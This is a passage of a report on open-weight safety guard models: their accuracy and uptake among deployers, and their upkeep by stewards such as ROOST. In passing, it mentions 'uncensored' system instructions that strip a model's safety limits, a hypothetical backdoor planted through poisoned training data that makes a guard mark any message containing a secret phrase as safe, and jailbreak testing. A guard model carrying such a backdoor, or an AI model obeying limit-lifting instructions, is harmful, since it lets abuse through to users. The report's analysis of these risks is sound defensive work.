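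The delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade of models to detect abuse in chats. Pereira, in *SafeChat*, explains that fast internal models clear the obvious cases and a language model scores the rest on several scales. The system handles millions of messages a day and replaced a more expensive design that sent every message to a language model. DoorDash staff can also test a new rule on past messages before switching it on, to see how many flags it would produce.

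DoorDash says safety incidents fell. A fall in incidents matters more to customers and drivers than precision does, but it is harder to attribute to the classifier, because incidents can also fall when a company changes its penalties or when its user base changes. Introducing the system in some cities before others would help separate these causes.

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes an Airbnb classifier that checks content against the company's rules on transparent pricing. It has to return a score within 200 milliseconds because users are waiting to publish. Airbnb trained a small open-weight model on its own examples, and it matched the quality of the leading commercial models in under 100 milliseconds, at about 1% of the cost. One model may be enough in a case like this, because a second would add delay and could improve the result only slightly. But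 the quality figures come from 10,000 held-out examples, so they are closer to the results of a well-designed local test than to a live error rate.

### Roblox's open models

Most publishers of open-weight guards do not see live traffic, but the gaming platform Roblox developed its safety models for its own users before releasing them. ROOST describes three of these models: one for requests for personal information, one for voice chat in 30 languages, and Sentinel, which looks for child grooming.

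ROOST's announcement gives no miss rates or false positive rates from Roblox's live chats. Roblox released a benchmark of synthetic conversations for the personal-information model, including tricks for evading detection. Other developers can use it to compare their classifiers, but because the conversations are synthetic, it cannot measure how often the model interrupts real players who have done nothing wrong.

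Sentinel addresses the base-rate problem differently, by adding up weak signals across a user's recent messages instead of judging each message alone. It refers suspicious patterns to investigators. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that 5% of a harmless user's messages look slightly suspicious, compared with 30% of a groomer's, and that the system examines 20 messages from each of 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom are groomers.

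| Suspicious messages needed for a flag | Groomers flagged | Harmless users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 89 | About 15,900 |
| 8 of 20 | 23 | About 3 |

Combining messages allows a much stricter rule than a single message could support, but the stricter rule misses most of the groomers. The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent. In real conversations, a harmless running joke could produce eight suspicious messages in a row, so the true number of false alarms would be higher.

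Sentinel's performance outside Roblox depends on the examples each team supplies, which include harmless conversations and ones the team has removed for endangering children. Version 2.0 includes software for testing the system on a team's own labelled data. ROOST also encourages members of its Model Community to share where their models overlap, what they miss and how much it costs to run them in sequence. If teams published their error rates with the base rate, threshold and sampling method, other deployers could judge whether the results apply to their own traffic.

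## Downloads, code and surveys: whether deployers use the models

There is far less evidence about whether deployers use guard models than about how accurate the models are. The easiest figures to find are download counts. *Open Collaboration in Action*, a December 2025 post for ROOST by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reported 90.5 million monthly downloads for a Falconsai classifier that detects "not safe for work" images, mainly sexual ones. It was the second most downloaded model of any kind on Hugging Face. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released about six weeks before the post, had just over 40,000 downloads.

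Chang and colleagues cite the Falconsai classifier's 90.5 million monthly downloads as a sign that developers need safety models. That is about 35 downloads every second, so most of them must come from programs rather than from people choosing a model. The figure still suggests that a lot of software relies on this classifier.

### What download counts measure

A developer whose automated tests fetch a new copy of a guard 300 times a day would add about 9,000 downloads a month. Five such developers would exceed the count for gpt-oss-safeguard, and about 10,000 would account for all of Falconsai's downloads. Download counts can just as easily understate use, since a company that downloads a guard once and copies it to its own servers adds one download, even if it then checks millions of messages a day.

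*The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, describes both problems and adds that automated downloads inflate the counts of small models most. It also notes that some developers get open models from sites other than Hugging Face, such as ModelScope. This could matter for a Chinese guard like Qwen3Guard.

Download counts are still useful for broad comparisons. *The ATOM Report* finds that they correlate strongly with the other available usage data. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular Hugging Face models have in common, reached nearly the same results after removing the models with the most downloads. But these findings concern large groups of models. If a single guard model has 40,000 downloads, a few automated users could account for most of them.

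To filter out misleading downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, because models from before 2023 account for a disproportionate share of downloads. This suits chat models, which developers replace quickly, but it would badly undercount downloads of guards. Llama Guard 4 was still Meta's newest guard in August 2026, but it was more than a year old by then, so the filter would have excluded all its new downloads.

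A better measure might compare each guard's downloads with those of the chat model it accompanies, such as Llama Guard 4's with Llama 4's. Chang and colleagues mention Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen's guards but give no download counts for them. Even with those counts, the ratio would be hard to interpret, because one guard can protect several chat models, and many people who download a chat model only experiment with it and have no users to protect.

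### Servers and public code

Scans of servers come closer to showing use, because they record which models people have installed. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find computers running Ollama, a free program that runs language models on the user's own machine. Ollama has no built-in password protection, so anyone who can reach a server can retrieve a list of its models.

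None of the ten most common models was a guard. The tenth, a version of Qwen, appeared in 306,757 of about 4.8 million daily server records, or 6.4%, so no single guard can have had a larger share. The third most common model, which converts text into numbers for search, is a supporting model like a guard rather than a chatbot. It appeared in about 14% of the records. Operators evidently do install supporting models when they see a need for them, but no single guard was even half as common as this one.

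All guards together could exceed 6.4%, because the ranking lists each size and version separately. The ranking by model family does not give their combined share either, since it would probably count Llama Guard 3, a modified Llama model, as Llama. Xu and colleagues have released aggregate data from their scans, which may be enough for others to count the guards.

These servers are also a poor sample of deployers. Many owners probably exposed them by mistake, and 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day. A careful company would keep its server behind a firewall and might run its guard on a different machine or with different software.

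In their scans, Xu and colleagues also followed servers whose version of Ollama had at least one of five known security flaws. For each flaw, no more than 2.9% of the affected servers had upgraded at the same address by the end of the study. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and some of those may have upgraded and moved to a new address. If operators treat guard models the same way, most will keep the version they first installed, and a maintainer's corrections will mainly reach new users.

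SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a similar scan by a security company's research team, found 175,108 Ollama servers. At least 201 of them used standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to drop its safety limits, and their operators presumably do not want a guard. These servers are about 0.1% of the total, though the true share is probably higher because the scan could read only some servers' instructions. SentinelLABS correctly describes all the servers it found as operating outside the guardrails that commercial platforms apply by default, but this does not show how many operators added a guard themselves.

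Public code can show whether an application sends its messages to a guard. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source AI agents with at least 100 GitHub stars each. Of the 148 agents that could run commands on a computer, 137 had an approval or authorisation control. Only eight of the 157 agents included tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks.

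Dai and colleagues sorted the safeguards into six groups, including approvals, permission rules and sandboxes, which confine an agent to a restricted part of the computer. Their results show that developers of popular agents usually limit what the agent can do. Because the study had no group for guard models, the results don't show how many developers also check what the agent reads and writes.

### Surveys and default settings

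Spisak, Greco and colleagues, in *The state of open source trust*, surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, about their practices in 2024. Across 110 responses, the average rating for the importance of safety was about 8 out of 10. Respondents' main request was better safety tests, followed by automated red teaming and better guardrails. At least one respondent reported using Granite Guardian.

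This sample probably overstates interest in open guards. Meta and IBM, which both make them, led the group's safety work, and about half of the respondents came from large companies. The key findings also omit the share of members who run a guard.

A high rating for safety is weak evidence that deployers use guard models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff at security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Nearly all of them recommended retrieval-augmented generation to reduce a language model's errors, but only one reported using it. Some recommended running models on the organisation's own servers but relied on commercial cloud models themselves. A survey about guard models would therefore need a question on which model and version is running, and no survey of trust and safety staff appears to have included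 one.

Default settings may influence use more than opinions do. Deployers on a commercial platform often get the provider's filters by default. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports that classifiers are the most common type of guardrail in commercial use, and gives three hosted services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon as examples. It bases this claim on a review of earlier work, not on a count of deployments. If the claim is correct, many deployers without an open guard have a closed one instead.

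People who run their own models start with less protection. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) identified 320,102 language-model services on the public internet, running on 15 software frameworks. It warns that such frameworks often have insecure default settings. Ollama, for example, does not check messages for harm unless a developer adds a guard.

Other software makes it easier to add a guard. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, reports that the open-source toolkit Guardrails AI works with LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) shows developers who use Red Hat's software how to test their guardrail settings on large public datasets. In both cases, the developer still has to decide to use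 a guard and set it up.

### Named deployments

Accounts from named organisations are better evidence of use because they identify a model and a task. According to Ponak, Mistral AI built Shieldstral to screen its own fine-tuning data and to check the inputs and outputs of the language models in its product Vibe. These internal uses make Mistral more likely to keep maintaining Shieldstral. Ponak does not give the number of messages Shieldstral checks in Vibe or its error rates there.

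IBM's use is better documented. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of detectors that IBM has run internally since late 2023, typically on thousands of requests a day. IBM also used them on InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit examples for training language models. A bot checked each submission, flagged possible violations of the project's code of conduct and blocked the automatic merge until a person had reviewed them. The bot processed more than 1,200 submissions, and about ten reviewers confirmed violations in 8.25% of them, or roughly 100.

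Only part of this system is an open guard. The detector for hateful, abusive and profane language is a small open model from the Granite Guardian family, but IBM trained several of the other detectors itself. The 8.25% figure covers all the detectors together, so it does not show how much the open model contributed.

The InstructLab results also show the base-rate problem in practice. IBM's self-harm detector had a precision of 96% on its test data but only 30–38% on InstructLab submissions. Its false positive rate was lower on the submissions (0.2–0.3%) than on the test data (2%), but precision still fell because very few submissions concerned self-harm.

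The public evidence about the use of gpt-oss-safeguard is mostly about testing. OpenAI names the safety company SafetyKit, the consultancy Tomoro, the chat platform Discord and ROOST as early testers, but does not report that any of them use the model regularly. OpenAI itself uses Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach it adapted for the open model.

On 8 December 2025, ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco, where 75 participants tried open safety models on their own problems. One project examined speech transcripts for signs of distress, and another tested policies written in languages other than English for humanitarian work. These projects show that specialists are interested, but a one-day trial is not evidence that deployers use the models to check every message on a service.

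Ponak reports that a handful of organisations in ROOST's community, which he does not name, run both reasoning guards and faster single-pass guards at different stages of their systems. The withdrawals of Perspective and LLM Guard left users stranded, which is evidence that some deployers come to depend on such tools.

### Why deployers go without

Nobody appears to have surveyed deployers who decided against using an open guard model. Researchers have measured several drawbacks that might deter them, but not how often those drawbacks determine the decision.

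Delay, one of the measured drawbacks of guards, is a good reason to avoid some of them, but not all. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on AI agents that control robots. In one set of tests on safe tasks, the three slowest guards made the agent take about 5, 15 and 20 times as long. Llama Guard was much faster. In one setting, the agent finished 9% sooner with it than without a guard, perhaps because false alarms ended some tasks early.

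Hardware is a more serious obstacle for small deployers. Cruz Filho and colleagues note that most open guards need a graphics card and take seconds per message on an ordinary processor. But the card can be inexpensive. To label their training data, the researchers ran a compressed version of Llama Guard 3 on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory and processed 3.4 prompts a second, or about 290,000 a day. Each batch of 12 prompts took about 3.5 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for a forum that can hold posts briefly, but awkward for live chat.

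Ponak provides the most direct evidence that cost affects deployers' decisions. Drawing on ROOST's work with them, he writes that cost often determines whether a service checks every message or only a sample. Some deployers may therefore have a guard but not run it on most of their traffic. Cheaper models and cascades make it more affordable to check every message.

In the robot study, guarded agents completed fewer safe tasks than unguarded ones, mainly because of false alarms. When Llama Guard checked information at an early stage, it wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks, and the agent completed 59.2% of safe tasks, compared with 61.9% without a guard. When Llama Guard checked the agent's detailed plans, it wrongly flagged 18.4%, possibly because the verbs in a plan sound more dangerous out of context.

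Deployers who choose a smaller guard model to save on hardware may get more complaints about harmless prompts being flagged. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3 on 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 4.8% of the prompts, and the 1-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 11.5%.

Some deployers find that no existing guard fits their rules or their data. IBM could have connected any open classifier to OneShield, but it trained its own models for many risks because, according to DeLuca and colleagues, good guardrails depend on high-quality data from real use. Airbnb likewise trained a classifier on its own examples to enforce its pricing rules. Policy prompts should reduce this problem, but a dedicated classifier can still be more accurate if it is trained on enough good examples, which large companies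 can collect but volunteer-run forums usually cannot.

Two further explanations are conjecture. The first is that deployers rely on the chatbot's own refusals. A developer who sees a chatbot refuse a few dangerous requests may think a guard is unnecessary. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies but still adds separate classifiers, because training does not prevent every harmful answer.

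Many deployers have no duty to use a guard. Meta, for example, strongly recommends guardrails for Muse Glimmer, but the model's licence does not require them. Respondents to the AI Alliance survey said their concern about safety came first from legal risk, then regulation, then customer satisfaction. A legal duty would therefore probably increase use, though some deployers might then install a guard and never check how well it works.

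### A study that would measure use

No published study appears to have measured the share of deployers who use open guards. A good one would start with public code, where researchers can check directly whether an application uses a guard. Its sampling could follow *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), which analysed 10,008 GitHub projects from four bands of popularity so that famous projects did not dominate. Only 846 contained settings for an AI agent, so a study of guards would also need a large initial sample. If it found open guards in 5% of 846 relevant applications, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points.

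For each application, the researchers would record the guard's name and version, whether it is on by default, and whether its output changes what users see. A project that only lists a guard as an optional component should not count as using it. Deployers who use closed moderation services need a separate category, because they have chosen a different kind of protection and should not be grouped with those who have none.

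Most commercial code is private, so the study would also need a survey of companies, forums and public bodies. The sample should come from a general list of organisations that run chatbots or host users' posts, since members of the ROOST Model Community are much more likely than others to use open guards. Respondents would state what share of messages the guard checks and when they last updated it, and supply a settings file as confirmation. Those who had never used a guard, or had stopped using one, would explain why.

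The results should report both the share of deployers that use an open guard and the share of messages it covers, because the two can differ widely. Suppose that five large services handle 90% of all messages and use open guards, while 95 small services do not. Then 5% of deployers would use an open guard, but up to 90% of messages would be covered. A maintainer deciding whom to help would need both figures, since the large services could probably maintain a guard themselves and the small ones could not.

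## Proposals and institutions for community stewardship

Services that cannot maintain a guard model themselves usually depend on the company that built it. The alternative is a steward, an organisation that maintains a shared tool on behalf of its users, regardless of who built it. Two non-profits do part of this job. ROOST distributes safety software and guard models, and MLCommons tests AI systems.

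### ROOST and its backers

ROOST began as a project at Columbia University and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. ROOST (2025) listed its founding partners as Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive) and four philanthropic organisations, including the Knight Foundation. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reported $27 million in funding, and Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported slightly more. François, in *Launching ROOST*, put the figure at $28 million but did not say how much each donor gave.

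ROOST is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it must serve a public purpose and donors can deduct their gifts. François, its president, stresses that it is not a corporate membership organisation. According to François's announcement, *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, the first board's seven directors are responsible for keeping ROOST's work independent. They include Mozilla president Mark Surman, former Taiwanese digital minister Audrey Tang and Google employee Vincent Courson. ROOST has since added three directors, including the journalist Maria Ressa.

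ROOST's *Project Roles* sets out who makes decisions about its software. Each project has one or more maintainers, who plan releases and choose which changes to accept. ROOST appoints the first maintainers, and they can appoint others. ROOST can also replace a maintainer who is inactive or behaves badly. When maintainers cannot agree, a Technical Design Committee can break the tie. Companies may employ maintainers but do not normally hold the role themselves.

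ROOST's board appoints its Technical Design Committee. The first members, introduced in Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*, serve for 18 months and include staff from OpenAI, Roblox, Bluesky, GitHub and Thorn. Bertucio's *Open by Design* explains that ROOST recruited this group itself and will decide how to choose the next one towards the end of the term. ROOST calls this approach "minimum viable governance", which means adding rules only when a project needs them. For now, users can comment publicly on plans but cannot elect committee members.

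Users have one strong protection, which is that ROOST's code is open source. Anyone can copy it and continue the project elsewhere, so ROOST has to keep contributors willing to stay.

In July 2025, ROOST also bought technology that might otherwise have disappeared, from Cove, a startup whose moderation software companies such as Notion used. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) calls buying the code "the easy part". Cove had run the software for its customers, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it for users to run themselves, and released it as Coop in February 2026. This is a useful precedent for rescuing an abandoned safety tool, but Coop is a review console, so ROOST did not have to obtain training data or retrain a model.

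### The ROOST Model Community

ROOST started its Model Community in late October 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. On the community's introductory page, ROOST defines an open safety model as one that is available free of charge, runs on any platform and was trained specifically for trust and safety work. ROOST also prefers licences that allow commercial use and don't restrict what people do with the model's verdicts, because a service may have to report a flagged image to the authorities.

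Formal partners must meet further eligibility criteria and commit to releasing their models' weights openly, gathering feedback from practitioners and helping them use the models. In return, ROOST promotes the models, helps write instructions for using them and passes on users' comments. The page lists no requirement for partners to retrain a model, fix faults by a deadline or support it for a set period.

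| Model | Maker | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | Zentropi | May 2026 |
| Suicide Prevention Guardrail | Mila, a research institute in Quebec | Mid-2026 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | August 2026 |
| PII Classifier, voice safety classifier and Sentinel | Roblox | Between August and October 2026 |
| PolicyLM | Musubi Labs | October 2026 |

Partners need not release everything they make openly. Zentropi requires a commercial licence for the image version of CoPE-B, according to its *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* page, so a forum that starts with the free text model may later depend on a commercial supplier for image moderation.

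#### Who may change the weights

Anyone can change their own copy of a model released under Apache 2.0, but only its maker can replace the official files that new users download. ROOST's rules on appointing and removing maintainers cover the software projects it hosts, and the Model Community's page gives ROOST no equivalent power over a partner's model. If Musubi stopped updating PolicyLM, for example, ROOST could recommend a volunteer's improved copy but could not appoint the volunteer as PolicyLM's maintainer.

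Mila may come to share more of this work. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) describes a partnership in which Mila develops safeguards for young people, and ROOST's community helps test, refine and distribute them. Mila is the only maker in the table that is not a company.

#### From feedback to a new version

Sentinel, Roblox's tool for spotting child grooming, is the clearest case of community feedback leading to a new release. According to ROOST, Roblox responded to that feedback with version 2.0, which is easier to install, lets teams test it on their own labelled data and shows reviewers what triggered an alert.

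These changes came within a year of the community's launch and make Sentinel more useful outside Roblox, but none of the listed changes involves retraining. ROOST and Musubi planned to report the findings of a workshop on 27 October 2026 to the community, but that plan does not commit any maker to changing its model's weights.

Outside ROOST, a public report has probably led to at least one fix. Meta's second Prompt Guard included a change that matches the weakness Aman Priyanshu had reported in the first. A public error report and an attentive maintainer may therefore be enough to fix a specific flaw without a formal community.

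### MLCommons and the transfer of Dynabench

MLCommons is also a non-profit, but it falls under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business associations. It can therefore serve the shared interests of an industry, whereas a charity has to serve the public. Its working group on AI risk maintains the AILuminate benchmark.

MLCommons has already taken over Dynabench, a platform built at Meta for testing AI models with people's help. Ordinary benchmarks become too easy as models improve, so Dynabench users try to write questions that a current model answers incorrectly. Other people check the answers, and the questions the model got wrong become part of a harder test. Researchers can then repeat the process with a better model.

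In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench to MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with Jigsaw, which never made such a transfer with Perspective. The Dynabench transfer shows that a company can hand a research tool to an outside body while people still use it. A guard model would be harder to transfer because the new maintainer would need the training examples as well as the software, and some of those examples might be private messages.

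### Ten requirements for a shared tool

Hartmann and colleagues drew on Perspective's failures to propose ten requirements for a successor, five technical (T1–T5) and five on governance (G1–G5). They assess existing tools against some of these requirements and find that no available classifier meets both T1 (reproducibility) and T2 (validity).

The table applies the requirements to three arrangements, based on their published rules and records. Llama Guard 4 stands for a single-company release.

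| Requirement | ROOST Model Community | MLCommons, with AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Reproducibility: record the model, data and measure behind each result, and fix the version | Partly: downloaded weights stay fixed, but policies may change | Mostly: numbered versions | Partly: weights stay fixed, but definitions may change |
| T2 Validity: state what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Varies by model and policy | Mostly: detailed hazard definitions | Partly: Meta's two sets of definitions differ |
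| T3 Contextuality: take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Partly: Sentinel uses earlier messages | Little: grades separate answers | Partly: can read a conversation |
| T4 Uncertainty: base scores on how far people agree | No common rule | No | No: scores reflect the model's confidence |
| T5 Multilinguality: test and report each language separately | No common rule | Partly: English and French | Partly: leaves some testing to developers |
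| G1 Independence: keep the tool open, free of any vendor's control and separate from what it evaluates | Partly: a charity hosts it, but makers control their models | Partly: companies help write tests of their own products | No |
| G2 Transparency: open the weights, training data and labelling rules to audit | Partly: requires open weights only | Partly: publishes definitions | Partly: training data is closed |
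| G3 Legitimacy: define harm with affected communities and record disagreement | Partly: anyone can contribute a policy | Partly: open group, mostly researchers and engineers | No: Meta chooses the categories |
| G4 Accountability: hold continuous independent audits and publish the remedies | Not yet | Partly: several sectors share oversight | No |
| G5 Sustainability: spread funding so that one funder's exit cannot end the service | Partly: several donors, shares unknown | Mostly: many organisations take part | No |

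Hartmann and colleagues rate MLCommons more highly, calling it a template for G1, G4 and G5. It does show that competitors can share a governing body. But AI companies in its working group help write the rules for testing chatbots, so the group is not fully separate from what it evaluates, and "partly" is a fairer rating for G1.

A low score in the table is sometimes reasonable. The ten requirements describe a research instrument, and a forum that only wants to hide spam can manage without scores that reflect human disagreement. A guard could also meet all ten and still leave a deployer with an unfixed security flaw, because none of them sets a deadline for fixing one. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and may leave out those of practitioners and affected communities. They also have not built anything to these requirements, so it is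 uncertain how well the requirements work together.

At least two of these proposals conflict. Taking into account who is speaking (T3) and publishing details about annotators (G2) both require collecting more personal data, often about people who already face abuse. Hartmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving the texts out of their archive.

To help make results reproducible, the lm-evaluation-harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI for testing language models, gives each test its own version number. Contributors raise the number whenever a change would affect results, and record the date and the reason. ROOST could apply the same rule to its shared policies with little effort.

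### Why volunteers can fix code more easily than weights

Open-source software depends on outsiders who find faults, fix them and send the fixes to the maintainer. For example, if a moderation program crashes whenever a message contains a certain emoji, a volunteer changes a few lines, another person reviews them, and automatic tests check that the rest of the program still works.

Suppose a guard model keeps flagging "I'm dead" as a suicide risk, though teenagers often write it when something is funny. Correcting the model itself takes several steps.

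1. The volunteer collects examples of both meanings, many of which are in private chats.
2. Several people label them under the same guidelines, with a specialist's help on the difficult ones.
3. Someone trains the model on a mixture of new and old examples, because training on the new ones alone could weaken it elsewhere.
4. Testers check that the model still recognises real suicide risk, including in other languages.
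5. The maintainer chooses a new threshold and publishes the new version.

Reviewers cannot check a retrained model by reading what changed, since retraining can alter billions of weights. They have to test the model's behaviour, and they may miss a hidden problem. A malicious contributor could, for example, add training examples that teach the model to mark any message containing a secret phrase as safe.

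How much outsiders can do with a guard model depends on what its developer released. The *MOF Specification* (2025), from LF AI & Data, a group within the Linux Foundation, sorts models into classes of openness. A Class III release includes the final weights, a technical report and a description of the data, so others can use, adapt and redistribute the model. Class II adds the training and testing code and the test data, so others can also understand how the developers trained the model and check its benchmark results. Most open guard models offer little more than Class III.

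For some harms, the training data can never be public. Roblox trained its voice classifier on more than 300,000 hours of its users' voice chats. The classifier's Apache licence lets anyone modify the model, but only Roblox can repeat the training. Child sexual abuse material is an even harder case. Shen reported many requests for an openly licensed classifier that finds new abuse images, and at the end of 2025 ROOST (2025) noted that some of the most urgently needed child-safety tools were still not openly available. OpenAI's restricted classifier, released almost a year later, does not fill that gap.

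Computing power is a minor obstacle for small updates. Retraining LLM Guard's classifier, for example, took one minute. Building a guard from scratch is a much larger job, and people's time can be scarcer than computing power. Mistral AI trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million samples. Checking 1% of them at ten seconds each would take volunteers about 1,500 hours.

All this weakens the protection that users of open-source code get from being able to copy it. If ROOST neglected Coop, another group could copy the code and have everything it needed to continue the project. A group that copied a neglected guard model would have the weights but usually not the training examples. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That is true of the copies people already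 have, but a model can remain available long after its maintainer has left, as LLM Guard's users discovered.

### A year of upkeep

No steward has published a budget for maintaining a guard model. Hartmann and colleagues decline to estimate one because the cost depends on the languages covered, the scope and the institution that does the work. The schedule below is a reasonable minimum for a text guard. Its hours and testing cost are illustrative calculations.

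| Task | How often | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer error reports and repair security flaws | As they arise | Staff or volunteer time |
| Keep the model working with new software | At each major software release | Staff time |
| Collect and label recent messages | Every three months | About 50 hours for 2,000 messages, with three people spending 30 seconds on each |
| Test the model on old and new messages, by language | Every three months | About $0.40 in computing for 80,000 texts of 500 tokens, at $0.01 per million tokens |
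| Retrain the model | When error rates rise noticeably | Under a minute of computing for a few hundred examples, far more for a full retraining |
| Set new thresholds and publish a list of changes | After each retraining | Staff time |
| Review the harm definitions with users | Once a year | Fees for outside participants |
| Commission an independent audit | Once a year | Auditors' fees |
| Keep old versions available and label them as replaced | All year | Storage, such as 52 gigabytes for CoPE-B |

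A steward would need funding for salaries more than for computers. Running a test costs almost nothing, but labelling alone would take about 200 hours a year, and answering users and investigating mistakes would take more time. Extra languages would add to the work because each needs its own examples and annotators.

Deployers also have to maintain the software that runs a model. Wikimedia's engineers had to upgrade vLLM, the program that runs their language models, before they could try CoPE-B, because their version did not support the model's design (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*). A volunteer-run forum may not have anyone who could do such an upgrade.

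According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), the small messaging platform Kyodo spends $260 a month, or $3,120 a year, on the review console Coop, which is 60% less than the alternatives. This doesn't cover maintaining a guard model, but it indicates what a service of that size might afford. If 100 such services each contributed an additional 10% of that amount to maintaining a guard model, they would raise about $31,000 a year, probably less than the cost of one full-time engineer.

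Larger funders would have to provide most of the money, and steady funding matters as much as the total. Hartmann and colleagues find no lasting funding model. Research grants usually end while classifiers still need maintenance, and a single payment is not enough for a classifier that needs new examples every year. Spread over five years, ROOST's $27 million would be $5.4 million a year, which also has to cover Coop and Osprey. That could support several guard models, but ROOST has not announced a fund for retraining its partners' models.

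Hartmann and colleagues propose that three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group would oversee model versions and labelling rules, archive benchmarks and take over tools that companies retire. This suits researchers who need to repeat old measurements, but an academic working group may not be the best body to provide the quick updates that a gaming platform would want for its guard model.

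### Can ROOST be independent of its funders?

OpenAI and Google, which both make chatbots that need guard models, gave money to ROOST. OpenAI also has a member on the design committee and supplied the Model Community's first model. François and two of ROOST's other leaders, Bertucio and Shen, used to work at Google, according to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*. Current funding and committee seats are a better reason for concern about bias than past jobs, which are weak evidence because few people have experience in this field without having worked at a large platform.

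Hugging Face, a ROOST partner, welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard in *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) but called for governance that goes "beyond corporate stewardship".

ROOST has good answers to concerns about its ties to companies. Its donors also include foundations, its meetings and plans are public, and anyone can copy its software for free. Companies also have the models and the experience, so a steward that refused to work with them would have little to maintain. These arguments are persuasive where ROOST distributes code, because outsiders can inspect and judge the code themselves.

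They are less persuasive when ROOST assesses a funder's product. For instance, Rodriguez and colleagues, including François and Shen, praised OpenAI's model card for its child-abuse classifier.

ROOST's research into child-abuse detection tools, launched in November 2026, is a harder test. Natural candidates for the study include products from OpenAI and Google, which fund ROOST, and from Thorn. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads the study, was Thorn's head of data science when she joined the design committee. ROOST could answer most doubts by publishing the method before the results, naming every tool and letting an outside group check the scoring. If it reported only averages or left the tools anonymous, deployers could not tell whether a funder's product had done badly.

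### Hosting documents and maintaining models

Another objection, which correctly describes the present arrangement, is that the Model Community mostly offers instructions, example policies and meetings while the models themselves become outdated. ROOST says on its page that developing open safety models is "not our primary purpose" and explains that models need sensitive data, computing power and a different process from code.

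The help is still valuable because many deployers' problems come from a badly written policy or a wrong threshold, which can be fixed without new weights. For instance, ROOST hosts a policy on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation that a small forum could hardly have written alone.

Such help cannot replace retraining indefinitely. One remedy would be for ROOST to settle how a model will be handed over when the model joins. A partner could agree to give at least six months' notice before it stops maintaining the model, and to give a successor its annotation guidelines, code and any training data it can lawfully share. These terms would not burden the partner while it maintained the model. Some companies might refuse, particularly over data, and ROOST would then have to accept either fewer models or weaker commitments. Publishing a refusal would still help deployers, who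 could consider it before building a service around the model.

### Shared tools without a single definition of harm

A common steward might also impose one idea of harm on everyone, as Perspective did with toxicity.

Communities can share a tool without sharing a definition of harmful content. Hartmann and colleagues propose several jointly governed classifiers for different purposes, instead of one general toxicity score, and a record of disagreements between groups. A steward could standardise version numbers, test formats and error reports while each community writes its own rules. ROOST's preference for models that follow a deployer's policy fits this approach.

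If every forum uses different rules, however, no single score can show which guard is best, and each community has to label its own test set. Large communities can do this, but speakers of a small language may lack the money or the annotators. A mediocre shared standard could serve them better than the freedom to set their own rules without the means to use it, so a steward that values local rules would need to pay for some of the local work.

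### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, defines an open-source software steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source products meant for commercial use and ensures they remain viable. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

ROOST probably fits this definition for Coop and Osprey, which it develops and supports. It is less certain that anyone would count as the steward of a guard model, for three reasons.

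- The Act defines software as computer code. A file of weights consists of numbers and needs code to run, so a package containing both would fit more easily than weights alone.
- The product must be free and open source, with its source code openly shared. An Apache licence grants the necessary rights, but lawyers could disagree about whether a model with secret training data has shared its source. Llama Guard would probably fail anyway, because Meta's licence restricts how people may use it.
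- The steward must keep the product viable. For most guards that is the maker's role, so OpenAI or Mistral AI is a more likely candidate than ROOST.

Even if the category did apply, stewards would have few obligations. They must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where they take part in development, report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act does not subject them to fines or require them to keep a classifier accurate. A high miss rate for one group of children would not count as a security flaw, although a trick that gets malicious prompts past a guard model might.

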